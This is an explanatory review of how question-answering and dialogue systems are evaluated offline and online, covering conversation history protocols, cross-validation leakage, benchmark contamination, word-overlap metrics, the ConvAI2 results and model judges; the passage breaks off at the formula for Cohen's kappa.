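# Offline and Online Evaluation of Question-Answering and Dialogue Systems

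## The two protocols and the terms needed to compare them

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a ranked list of documents. Biancofiore, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Interactive Question Answering Systems* (ACM Computing Surveys), define the basic task as a single step. The system picks the answer that best satisfies the question from a set of possible answers, which includes an empty one for questions it cannot handle. A dialogue system exchanges a series of messages with a person. Task-oriented dialogue systems carry out a job such as booking a restaurant table, while others exist for the conversation itself. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text), answer questions, carry out tasks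 and hold conversations.

Questions in a conversation depend on what came before. Someone who asks where the President of the United States was born may then ask "Where did he graduate from?", and the system must keep track of the first question to identify "he". Biancofiore and colleagues use the term conversational question answering for systems that keep track of earlier turns in this way. Some systems also ask clarifying questions. For example, "When was Milan founded?" could refer to the city or the football club, so a sensible reply is to ask which one the user means.

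Scoring a system on separate questions is fairly simple because researchers can write the questions and correct answers once, then run any number of systems on the same list. This method assumes that later test conditions do not depend on what the system did earlier, as *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) spells out. The assumption fails in conversation, because the user's next question depends on the system's last answer. A user who gets a wrong answer may rephrase, give up, or believe it and base the next question on it. Two systems given the same opening question can therefore face quite different questions by the third turn, leaving no common list on which to compare them.

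The value of a conversation also depends on the user. Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Information Seeking*, point out that the same exchange may be good for one user and poor for another who is in a hurry or needs to be very sure of the conclusion.

### Offline and online evaluation

In their survey, Biancofiore and colleagues divide evaluation protocols into two types. Offline evaluation scores a system on a dataset that researchers compiled beforehand, without real users, and often uses cross-validation (testing on each part of the dataset in turn). Online evaluation tests the system with real users, through user studies or measures of its performance in operation. One offline study in the survey rated the naturalness of a system's replies with BLEU, an algorithm that counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference text. One online study asked people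 in live sessions to rate the system's utterances on a graded scale, and another recorded the average time users took to complete a task.

Other authors distinguish offline from online evaluation differently. In *Online Evaluation for Information Retrieval*, Hofmann, Li and Radlinski define online evaluation as releasing a search system to real users and observing them as they use it for their own purposes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses the term in the same narrow way, for monitoring a product in service and for A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. Zamani and colleagues also count laboratory sessions and crowdsourced sessions (with participants hired over the internet) as online, but they classify evaluation with simulated users, which are programs that play the user's part, as offline. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*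 (2025) uses the term most broadly, counting even a reactive simulation as online. Because a program chatting with a chatbot is offline evaluation in one survey and online in another, a reader who compares results across papers has to check which meaning applies.

From here on, "online" means, as it does for Zamani and colleagues, that a real person takes part in the session, either a recruited participant or an actual user of the product. The term covers both because both react to what the system has just produced, which a stored script cannot do. Users arrive with their own needs and can leave at any moment, while paid participants usually work on a task someone else chose.

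A study with human judges can still be offline. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) describe static evaluation, in which people read an excerpt from a recorded conversation between two humans and rate a single reply that the system has added to it. This procedure is offline because the raters never talk to the system.

### What a protocol fixes and what it leaves free

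Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, give a notation that makes the difference exact. A human questioner $\mathcal{H}$ talks to a system $\mathcal{M}$ about a passage of text $P$ that only the system can read. At turn $i$ of the conversation,

$$Q_i \sim \mathcal{H}(Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1})$$

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, Q_i)$$

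The sign $\sim$ means that the left-hand side is drawn from the distribution on the right-hand side, because two people may well ask different questions after the same earlier turns. The system draws its answer given those turns, the passage and the new question. The difficulty comes entirely from the first line, where the system's own answers, up to $A_{i-1}$, help determine the next question.

A recorded dataset contains questions $Q_1^*, Q_2^*, \ldots$ that someone asked a different answerer. The questions and their order stay the same whatever the system under test replies. Researchers then have to decide which earlier answers the system sees. With gold history, it sees the reference answers stored in the dataset, $A_1^*, A_2^*, \ldots$, and with predicted history, it sees its own earlier answers.

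A conversation adapted from the survey by Biancofiore and colleagues shows the effect of such choices. A user asks who founded Apple, then "When was he born?", then "When was it founded?" Suppose the dataset stores the answers Steve Jobs, 24 February 1955 and 1 April 1976. The system under test answers the first question with Steve Wozniak, which is also correct because Apple had three founders.

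Evaluations differ in who asks the questions. In a recorded script, the next question is "When was he born?" whatever the system has just answered. A person who has just read Wozniak's name might ask the same question and mean Wozniak, or might ask whether anyone else was involved. A simulated user can also react to the answer, to the extent that it imitates a person well.

The two protocols differ in the conversation history they give the system. Gold history replaces the system's first answer, Wozniak, with the reference answer, Steve Jobs, so the system gives Jobs's birthday and scores a point. Predicted history keeps Wozniak, so the system replies 11 August 1950 and loses the point, even though that answer is right in the conversation it is having. The question about the company is unaffected because "it" means Apple in both cases.

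*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, uses gold history, giving every system the full recorded conversation and scoring only the reply to the last turn. Its designers chose this because recorded follow-ups can stop making sense once a system's answers differ from the transcript, and because every system then works from the same context. The drawback is that each system continues a conversation containing answers it did not give. Gao, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, describe each recorded question as a branching point. The score measures how good the system's first step away from the recorded conversation is, but not how well the system copes with the consequences of its own earlier steps. They call this off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

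The borrowed history also changes the score itself, including for recent models. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) took five real conversations of more than 20 turns between users and role-playing chatbots. It kept the user's messages and the plot events but rewrote the chatbot's side into a better version and a worse one. Four systems then continued each version. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13. The sample is small, and role-play differs from answering factual questions. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking of systems may stay the same despite such shifts. Even so, the score can't be read as a property of the system alone.

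For that reason, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) treats the choice of history as a part of the experimental treatment that researchers should report. It proposes an experiment that holds the final question and the model constant and compares three conditions: the complete history, the user's messages without the system's answers, and the final question alone. In the Apple conversation, "When was he born?" makes no sense alone and little sense with only the user's earlier messages, because the system supplied the name that "he" refers to.

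**The judge** can be a program, an annotator, the person who asked the question, or a language model. A program that compares text with the stored answer rejects Wozniak's birthday, while an annotator with an encyclopedia accepts it. The person who asked is poorly placed to judge because they did not know the answer. Li and colleagues met this problem when they had people question four systems and grade the answers. Graders tended to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question without checking the passage, so the researchers added two more annotators for each conversation.

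**Outcome measured.** One study may count matches with the stored answers. Another may measure whether users learned what they wanted to know, how long it took, or whether they were satisfied. A system can do well on one of these outcomes and poorly on another. Zamani and colleagues cite research in which people completed their searches but were frustrated, and a study of recommendation systems in which longer sessions led to better recommendations and happier users.

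In practice the choices come in bundles.

| Kind of study | Who asks | History the system sees | Usual judge | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions from a dataset | Dataset | None | Comparison with reference answer | Share of correct answers |
| Replayed conversation | Dataset | Gold or predicted | Comparison with reference answer, or a model judge | Score for each reply |
| Simulated user | Program | The system's own answers | Model judge | Score for replies or whole conversation |
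| Recruited participants | Person with an assigned task | The system's own answers | Participant or separate annotators | Correctness, ratings, time taken |
| Live use | Person with a need of their own | The system's own answers | The user, often only through behaviour | Ratings, continued use |

### How common each protocol is

Biancofiore and colleagues list 42 question-answering systems with the type of evaluation each one received. Researchers evaluated 31 of them offline only, 5 online only and 6 both ways. The choice closely follows the purpose of the work. Of the 26 systems for which the survey gives system performance as the main challenge, 23 were evaluated offline only and 3 both ways. Of the 11 systems whose developers cared most about user experience, trust and transparency, 6 had some online evaluation. Offline evaluation is even more common among recent systems. Of the 13 from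 2021 to 2023, 12 were evaluated offline only and one online only.

These figures come from a sample, which the survey describes as a snapshot of a longer list kept online, and they exclude task-oriented chatbots. Many of the systems answer isolated questions about a picture or a database, so offline evaluation misses little conversation. But chat systems are also evaluated mostly offline. Finch and Choi reviewed 20 papers on open-ended dialogue, published from 2018 to 2020, and found automatic metrics in 17, human ratings of excerpts in 16, and ratings by people who had talked to the system in only 2. The move to language models does not seem to have changed this much. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports that automatic methods still mostly score single turns against a fixed dialogue history.

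### Three kinds of validity

Whether an offline score is good enough depends on the claim that researchers want to rest on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the possible failures with a scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, whose 2002 book is a standard work on experimental design. Three parts of the scheme matter most for comparing protocols. (A fourth, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether there are enough data, properly analysed, to support the claim.)

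Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to check tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. The example of Wozniak's birthday shows a small failure of construct validity, because the test's designers want to measure correctness but the comparison with a stored answer measures agreement with one transcript. A score can also be too high, as when a fluent or long-winded answer earns a higher mark than its content deserves.

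Internal validity is the extent to which a difference in scores can be attributed to the difference between the systems. If a company offers one assistant in March and another in April, and April's users are more satisfied, the new assistant may be better. But the school term may also have ended, leaving fewer hard questions, or the supplier may have updated the underlying model partway through. Randomly assigning users to the two assistants during the same weeks, with the model versions frozen, rules out the last two explanations. Replaying a dataset does much the same more simply, since every system gets identical questions. In free conversation, random assignment still allows a difference in final satisfaction to be attributed to the assistants, but comparing their third answers is no longer fair, because by then the two groups are asking different things.

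External validity is whether a result holds for people, tasks and times other than those in the study. Wang (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested this for the most common kind of language-model benchmark, in which researchers send a model one question at a time through a programming interface. In the study, 800 real users asked ChatGPT and Gemini benchmark questions and other prepared questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT keeps a memory of the user, and Gemini can draw on the user's search history, so both products adapt to the individual. The answers users received varied consistently more than those from the offline runs. The researchers supplied the questions in both cases, so the gap appeared even without follow-up questions.

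## Fixed datasets and cross-validation

### How researchers build a conversational dataset

Researchers usually make fixed datasets for conversational question answering by paying people to hold the conversations. For *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) recruited pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One worker, the student, saw the title of a section from a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph. The other, the teacher, could read the whole section. The student asked questions to learn as much as possible about the hidden text, and the teacher answered by marking a stretch of it, up to about 30 words long, or by choosing "no answer". A conversation ended after twelve answers, after more than two unanswerable questions, or when either person wanted to stop. The dataset contains 13,594 conversations with 98,407 questions. The team checked 100 questions by hand and found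 that in 86 of them a reader needs the context to tell who or what the question refers to.

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) let both the questioner and the answerer read the passage. The answerer highlighted the evidence and then edited it into a natural reply, so the answer to "How many?" can be "Three" even if no phrase in the passage gives the number. The dataset has 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations.

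Many questions have more than one acceptable answer, so both teams collected extra reference answers for each test question, four in QuAC and three in CoQA. New annotators, like systems under test, tend to drift from the recorded answers, so Reddy and colleagues made the task a game in which annotators answered a question, saw the original answer, and tried to match the original at the next turn. In a pilot, this raised agreement between people by 5.4% on a word-overlap score.

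Recruiting and filtering affect what a dataset contains. For QuAC, Choi and colleagues chose articles about people because asking good questions about other topics took more background knowledge, and their later filters increased the share of entertainers. They paid more per question as a conversation grew longer. They also excluded from scoring the tenth or so of questions on which people's answers agreed least. A high score on QuAC therefore reflects performance on fairly clear questions, many of them about entertainers, from people paid to keep asking.

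### Held-out tests and K-fold cross-validation

A system that has already seen the test questions can score well from memory, so researchers keep some of the data out of training. QuAC has 83,568 questions for training, 7,354 for development (choosing between versions of a system) and 7,353 for the final test. No Wikipedia section appears in more than one of these parts.

With only a few hundred items, a held-out test set is either too small to measure anything or so large that little remains for training. K-fold cross-validation uses every item for both purposes, at different times:

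1. Shuffle the $n$ items and divide them into $K$ equal parts, called folds. Ten is a common choice.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the system on the others.
3. Score the fitted system on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each remaining fold, fitting the system afresh every time.
5. Average the scores of all $n$ items.

In the notation of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, slightly adapted, the result is

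$$e_i = \ell\big(\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(CV)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its correct label, $k(i)$ is the fold that contains it, and $\hat f^{(-k(i))}$ is the system fitted without that fold. The penalty $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is one minus the average penalty.

Repeatedly testing on a new random tenth of the data would also work, but it would test some items more often than others. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that this imbalance adds noise to the estimate. To a first approximation, k-fold avoids this noise because every item counts equally, and the number of folds makes no difference. Their proof assumes that items are independent, but turns in the same conversation depend on one another.

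### An example with real sessions

*Automated Performance Assessment in Interactive QA*, a short 2006 conference paper by Chai, Baldwin and Zhang, applies the method to conversations. It tests whether a system can tell from the user's next question that its last answer was bad. Eleven people each looked for information on four topics: the 2004 presidential debates, Tom Cruise, Hawaii and Pompeii. They thought they were using an automatic system, but a hidden human operator controlled the replies. After each question, a random number generator decided whether the operator would supply a correct passage or let a search engine return something from a collection unlikely to hold the answer. The study had 44 sessions with 456 exchanges, and about 44% of the answers were problematic.

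The researchers then trained classifiers to label each answer as fine or problematic. The inputs included whether the next question asked for the same type of thing, whether it introduced any new names, and how similar it was to the previous question. In each of the ten rounds, the classifiers were trained on 90% of the data and tested on the other 10%. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for always guessing "fine".

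That figure is probably somewhat inflated. Chai and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier on five sets of inputs and highlighted the best results, and the highest of fifteen noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. A stricter procedure would choose the classifier and its inputs using only the training data in each round of cross-validation. Chai and colleagues also do not report whether exchanges from one session always stayed in the same fold.

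### Why folds must keep conversations whole

When 100 conversations of 10 turns each are split at random by turn into ten folds, an average of about eight of the other nine turns from a test turn's conversation end up in the training data. The chance that none do is less than one in a billion. The system is then tested on turns whose topic, user and earlier wording already appeared in training. Assigning whole conversations to folds, ten to each, prevents this overlap.

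Leakage of this kind can raise or lower scores. In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) studied how well the next move in a dialogue (a request or a confirmation, for example) can be predicted from the five utterances before it. They deliberately placed the preceding turn of a test dialogue, with its label, in the training data of a simple word-based classifier. The score rose when the next move repeated the previous one, because the leaked label was the right answer, and fell when the move changed, because the label misled the classifier.

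In recordings of meetings, the gain was 0.22 and the loss 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. The loss applies to changes of move, which make up 77% of the cases, so the gain and loss nearly cancel in the overall average (+0.051 against −0.055). A normal-looking average therefore does not show that the folds are clean. The effect also depends on the learner, since a fine-tuned neural network showed no detectable change.

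Amini and colleagues created the leaks themselves in datasets whose official splits are clean, so they did not show that any published score is wrong. But of 78 dialogue studies they reviewed, 4 reported splitting by these short windows of turns, and 22 did not clearly state what they split by.

The danger is smaller than usual in the 2006 sessions because the bad answers were chosen at random, so the label of one exchange is little help in predicting the label of the next. But a user's habits, such as rephrasing a failed question or giving up on it, persist through a session.

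Splitting a dataset by conversation can still put the same speakers in both the training and test data. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that half of earlier studies on one well-known corpus of emotional speech divided the recordings of its ten speakers at random. They did so even though a speaker's clips often contain the partner's voice. In *Real-TurnTurk*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) did split by conversation when they tested rules for predicting when a Turkish speaker is about to finish, but each of the 11 conversations includes one of two recurring speakers. The team therefore treats its score as an upper limit on performance with unfamiliar speakers.

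The general rule comes from medicine, where one patient often supplies many records. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the people on whom doctors will use the system. The same customers can therefore appear in both the training and test data for a chatbot that will serve returning customers, but if it will serve strangers, all of a customer's conversations have to be in the same fold.

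### How precise the score is

Clean folds do not make the turns independent, which affects how reliable the result is. For $n$ independent items with accuracy $p$, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 independent turns, it is 1.3 percentage points.

If a system misunderstands a user early in a conversation, however, several later turns will probably fail too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, names QuAC among the datasets with this property and recommends a standard error that allows for related questions. For a large dataset it is approximately

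$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^{2}}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)$$

The score of turn $i$ in conversation $c$ is $s_{i,c}$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all turns. $D_c$ is the sum of the deviations $s_{i,c}-\bar s$ over the turns of conversation $c$, so it is far from zero when those turns succeed or fail together and close to zero when good and bad turns balance out. If every conversation has $m$ turns and any two turns in the same conversation have correlation $\rho$, the formula simplifies to the ordinary standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.

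With 10 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the expression under the root is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The 1,000 turns carry as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 85%, compared with 77.5% to 82.5% under the simple formula. A three-point difference between two systems might therefore look clear under the simple formula when the correct one would not distinguish them.

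The correction can be larger than this. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.1 times on another reading test. The correction matters little when an effect is large. If we assume the same correlation of 0.3 for the 2006 sessions, which averaged about ten exchanges, the decision tree's standard error is about 4 points, well below its 17-point lead over guessing.

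Cross-validation adds another source of error because the training sets overlap, which makes the results of different folds correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated a hard case with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

### Test questions that resemble training questions

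Test data can leak into training data even when every conversation or question is a separate item, because people ask the same things. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined the factual questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The datasets' creators had split them at random, and no test question exactly matched a training question.

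Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training data. The researchers then checked 1,000 questions from each test set by hand and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training data, usually differing by one or two words. A typical pair was "who plays Max's voice in A Goofy Movie" and "who does Max's voice in A Goofy Movie".

The scores on Natural Questions show how much this matters. They give the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

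| System | All questions | Question also in training | Neither question nor answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up documents | 51.4 | 71.3 | 34.5 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 0.0 |

A method that can only copy answers from the training set matches BART overall. Repeated questions are legitimate in themselves, since real users also repeat each other's questions, and Lewis and colleagues treat recall as the most basic skill a question-answering system needs. But a single average score doesn't show how well a system finds answers it can't recall.

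Dialogue datasets have the same fault in a cruder form. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (Wen, Luo and Mou, 2022) found that 23% of test samples in DailyDialog and 34% in OpenSubtitles were identical to training samples. DailyDialog comes from websites for learners of English, which probably share materials, and OpenSubtitles counts some remakes and alternative versions of a film as separate films. Given the line "Nice to see you, Patrick", a model trained on DailyDialog replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match." Nothing in the greeting suggests Bob, but the same exchange was in the training data. On DailyDialog, the model's score for word overlap with the reference replies fell from about 34 to about 8 after the team removed near-duplicates from the test set.

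Wen and colleagues published cleaned versions, but the original still caused problems in 2026. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) reports that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues match a training dialogue word for word. Researchers who cross-validate on such data can avoid this overlap by deleting duplicates first or by keeping each group of duplicates in one fold.

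### Test questions in a language model's training data

Changing the folds does not help if test data leaked before the researcher received the dataset. Developers first train language models on vast collections of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how published test questions get into that text directly, when developers scrape the files, and indirectly, through blog posts, teaching materials and solutions. Some developers also include test items on purpose. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks are hard to exclude reliably because they spread quickly across forums and derived datasets.

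Finding the source text of a question in the training data is less serious than finding the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged more than 90% of QuAC items as possibly contaminated. In every overlap the team inspected, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers.

Recent evidence of leaked answers is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four models that had only been pre-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set that had not appeared in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval (a programming test), 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80% of those in GSM8K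 (school mathematics). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, none and 1%, respectively. All four models reproduced less than 0.5% of TriviaQA.

The researchers then recomputed the average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But it is also lenient, because it counts only word-for-word copies of both question and answer as leaks.

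In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much exposure to test questions raises a score. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks with four options each, where only a secret fact identified the right option. Singh then trained two versions of the same model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, so paraphrasing an old test does not remove the effect of exposure. However, training repeated each secret 32 times, so these figures do not show how much a model gains from seeing a question once on a web page.

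Cross-validation cannot detect that a language model's pre-training data contained the test questions. Suppose the data contained GSM8K, and a team tries several prompts on nine folds of that dataset and tests the best one on the tenth. The team learns whether the prompt works on questions that it did not use to choose the prompt. The same holds if the team uses the nine folds to train a classifier or to set a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. But the model may have memorized the questions in the tenth fold as well as those in the other nine. If the team fits nothing, $\hat f$ is the same for every fold and the cross-validation formula gives the model's plain average over the dataset.

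Evaluators can guard against leakage by using questions that the model cannot have seen. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test whose creators kept the questions and answers off the public web until its release. After that, they can enter the training data of later models. The researchers also compared models with different training cutoffs, since an advantage for models with later cutoffs can be a sign of leakage.

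### What a fixed dataset does well

Despite these problems, a fixed dataset can be reused, whereas live sessions must be run again for each new system. Choi and colleagues paid about $0.33 per question for QuAC, or roughly $32,000 in total before the extra reference answers. Any team can now test a new system on it for little more than the cost of running the system.

Testing every system on the same questions also makes comparisons more precise. Miller recommends subtracting two systems' scores question by question, which removes much of the noise if the systems tend to do badly on the same questions. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the systems has half the variance it would have on two separate sets of questions.

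Even when the questions are fixed, a model's answers can vary between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, notes that one model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this variation.

Fixed datasets have the greatest advantage over live testing in rare and dangerous cases. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a user describing an overdose, a company would need about a million live conversations to collect 100 examples, and a bad reply in any of them could lead to a death. Researchers can instead write the 100 messages themselves and test every new version of the system on them before anyone uses it.

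### New items from the same source

Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation tracks the average error of the models that the same procedure would fit to other samples from the population more closely than it tracks the error of the particular model in hand. That average is useful to a researcher comparing two training methods, but a company about to release a classifier wants to know the error of that specific classifier.

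In both cases the new items come from the same source as the old ones. To test a system on a different source, a researcher has to arrange the data for that purpose. *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions* (2020) describes a study that used dialogues from several collections, leaving out one dialogue at a time and then, as a partial check on whether the method carried over, one whole collection at a time. For the same reason, Reddy and colleagues used CoQA's Reddit and science passages only for testing.

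Cross-validating the 2006 study with each participant's sessions kept in the same fold would estimate how well the classifier works for a twelfth participant who has the same four topics and a system that gives bad answers 44% of the time. People asking their own questions may react differently to a bad answer, and the system's error rate may also change. If a later system answered 90% of questions well, always guessing that the answer was good would be right 90% of the time, and we could not tell from the cross-validated accuracy of 73.8% whether the decision tree would do better.

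## Scoring answers without users

The classifier in the 2006 study chose between two labels, so researchers could score its answers just by comparing labels. Free-text answers are harder to score because people can word the same answer in many ways. The two main automated methods are to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer and to have a language model grade it.

### Counting shared words

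Exact match, the strictest method, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after a program has removed capital letters, punctuation and articles. Word-level F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision ($P$), the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall ($R$), the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

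Suppose a dataset contains the question "Where did Mark Spitz win seven gold medals?" with the reference answer "the 1972 Olympic Games in Munich", which has five words without the article. One system answers "Munich 1972", which is right. Both words are in the reference, so precision is 1, but the reference has three other words, so recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. Another system answers "the 1976 Olympic Games in Munich", which is wrong, since the 1976 Games were in Montreal. Four of its five words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The wrong answer scores higher because F1 gives "in" and "Games" as much weight as the year.

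BLEU, which researchers first developed for machine translation, also rewards words that appear in the same order. For a single answer it is

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\,(P_1 P_2 \cdots P_N)^{1/N}$$

where $P_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $b$ lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. The usual choice is $N = 4$. The wrong answer about Munich gets $\frac{4}{5}$, $\frac{3}{4}$, $\frac{2}{3}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$ for sequences of one to four words, so its score is the fourth root of 0.2, or 0.67. The right answer, "Munich 1972", contains a single two-word sequence, which does not occur in the reference. This makes $P_2$ zero and therefore the whole score zero. Modern versions add a small constant to avoid exact zeros.

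The problem is worse in conversation because two good replies may mean different things. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* by Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply declines and proposes something active. A system that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing has replied sensibly, but its BLEU score is 0.

### Comparing the counts with human ratings

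To find out how often such failures matter, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of Ubuntu technical support chats. For each conversation they prepared five possible replies: one drawn at random, three chosen or written by different dialogue systems, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed little with the others, then correlated the average ratings with the automatic scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

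On Twitter, the correlation with human ratings was 0.39 for BLEU-2 and 0.14 for BLEU-4. On Ubuntu, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.11, and no automatic score had a statistically significant correlation. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good.

Liu and colleagues had only one reference for each conversation, and they expect BLEU to do better on narrower tasks with fewer good replies. They also had only 100 replies per collection, so the true correlation for BLEU-2 on Ubuntu could be as high as about 0.25. Even that would be far too weak to choose between similar systems, but researchers kept using BLEU. It appears in 14 of the 20 later papers that Finch and Choi reviewed.

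*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that tested automatic scores on whole systems. Twenty-three teams entered chatbots built to get to know a stranger in small talk. The organisers first ranked the chatbots on hidden recorded conversations, using F1, a measure of how well the chatbot predicts each word, and Hits@1, how often it picks the recorded reply out of 20 candidates. They invited the top seven teams to a second round, and six took part. Paid workers chatted with each system for a few turns and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4, giving 100 ratings per system.

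| Team | Place on automatic scores | Hits@1 (%) | F1 (%) | Rating by people (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Little Baby | 7 | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |

Hugging Face led on all three automatic scores, but human judges rated Lost in Conversation highest, and it won the grand prize. The system that came second on automatic scores came last with the judges. Human chat partners, whom the judges rated in the same way, scored 3.48.

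The organisers read a sample of the conversations to find out why the order had changed. A common complaint was that the Hugging Face chatbot asked too many questions. Over its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Each question might be a fine reply by itself, so the problem shows only over several turns. The automatic metrics scored one reply at a time, with Hits@1 using the gold history. Dinan and colleagues call this explanation tentative, since they found it by reading the conversations after the results were in.

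"The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)" reports that a chatbot could beat every entrant on F1, with a score of 19.6, by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words from the training data. The automatic scores were still useful for cutting 23 entries to seven, because very bad systems score badly on everything. They worked less well for ranking systems of similar quality, which is what researchers usually want them to do.

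### How model judges work

A model judge is a language model that grades another system's output. It receives instructions, the question and the answer, and returns a verdict in one of three common forms.

The simplest score is a label. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a judge the question, the passage, the reference answer, a system's answer and six worked examples, and had it mark the system's answer correct or incorrect. Valid alternatives to the reference counted as correct, so the judge could accept Steve Wozniak as a founder of Apple even if the dataset listed only Steve Jobs.

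Other researchers have the judge grade answers on a rubric, often without a reference answer. MentalChat16K, a test of chatbots that offer emotional support, has the judge write a short explanation and then give grades from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, such as active listening and safety. Its prompt describes what each grade means and tells the judge to ignore the length of the answer. The third form is comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two outputs. Some researchers also have a simulated user rate the conversation it has just had, which raises further problems.

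### Measuring agreement with people

Before relying on a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample. For instance, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) uses 1,200 human labels to check both a model judge and a program that extracts the final answer by matching text patterns. The labels cover 100 answers from each of three models on each of four tests.

The share of verdicts on which judge and human agree is easy to understand but can mislead. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

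$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

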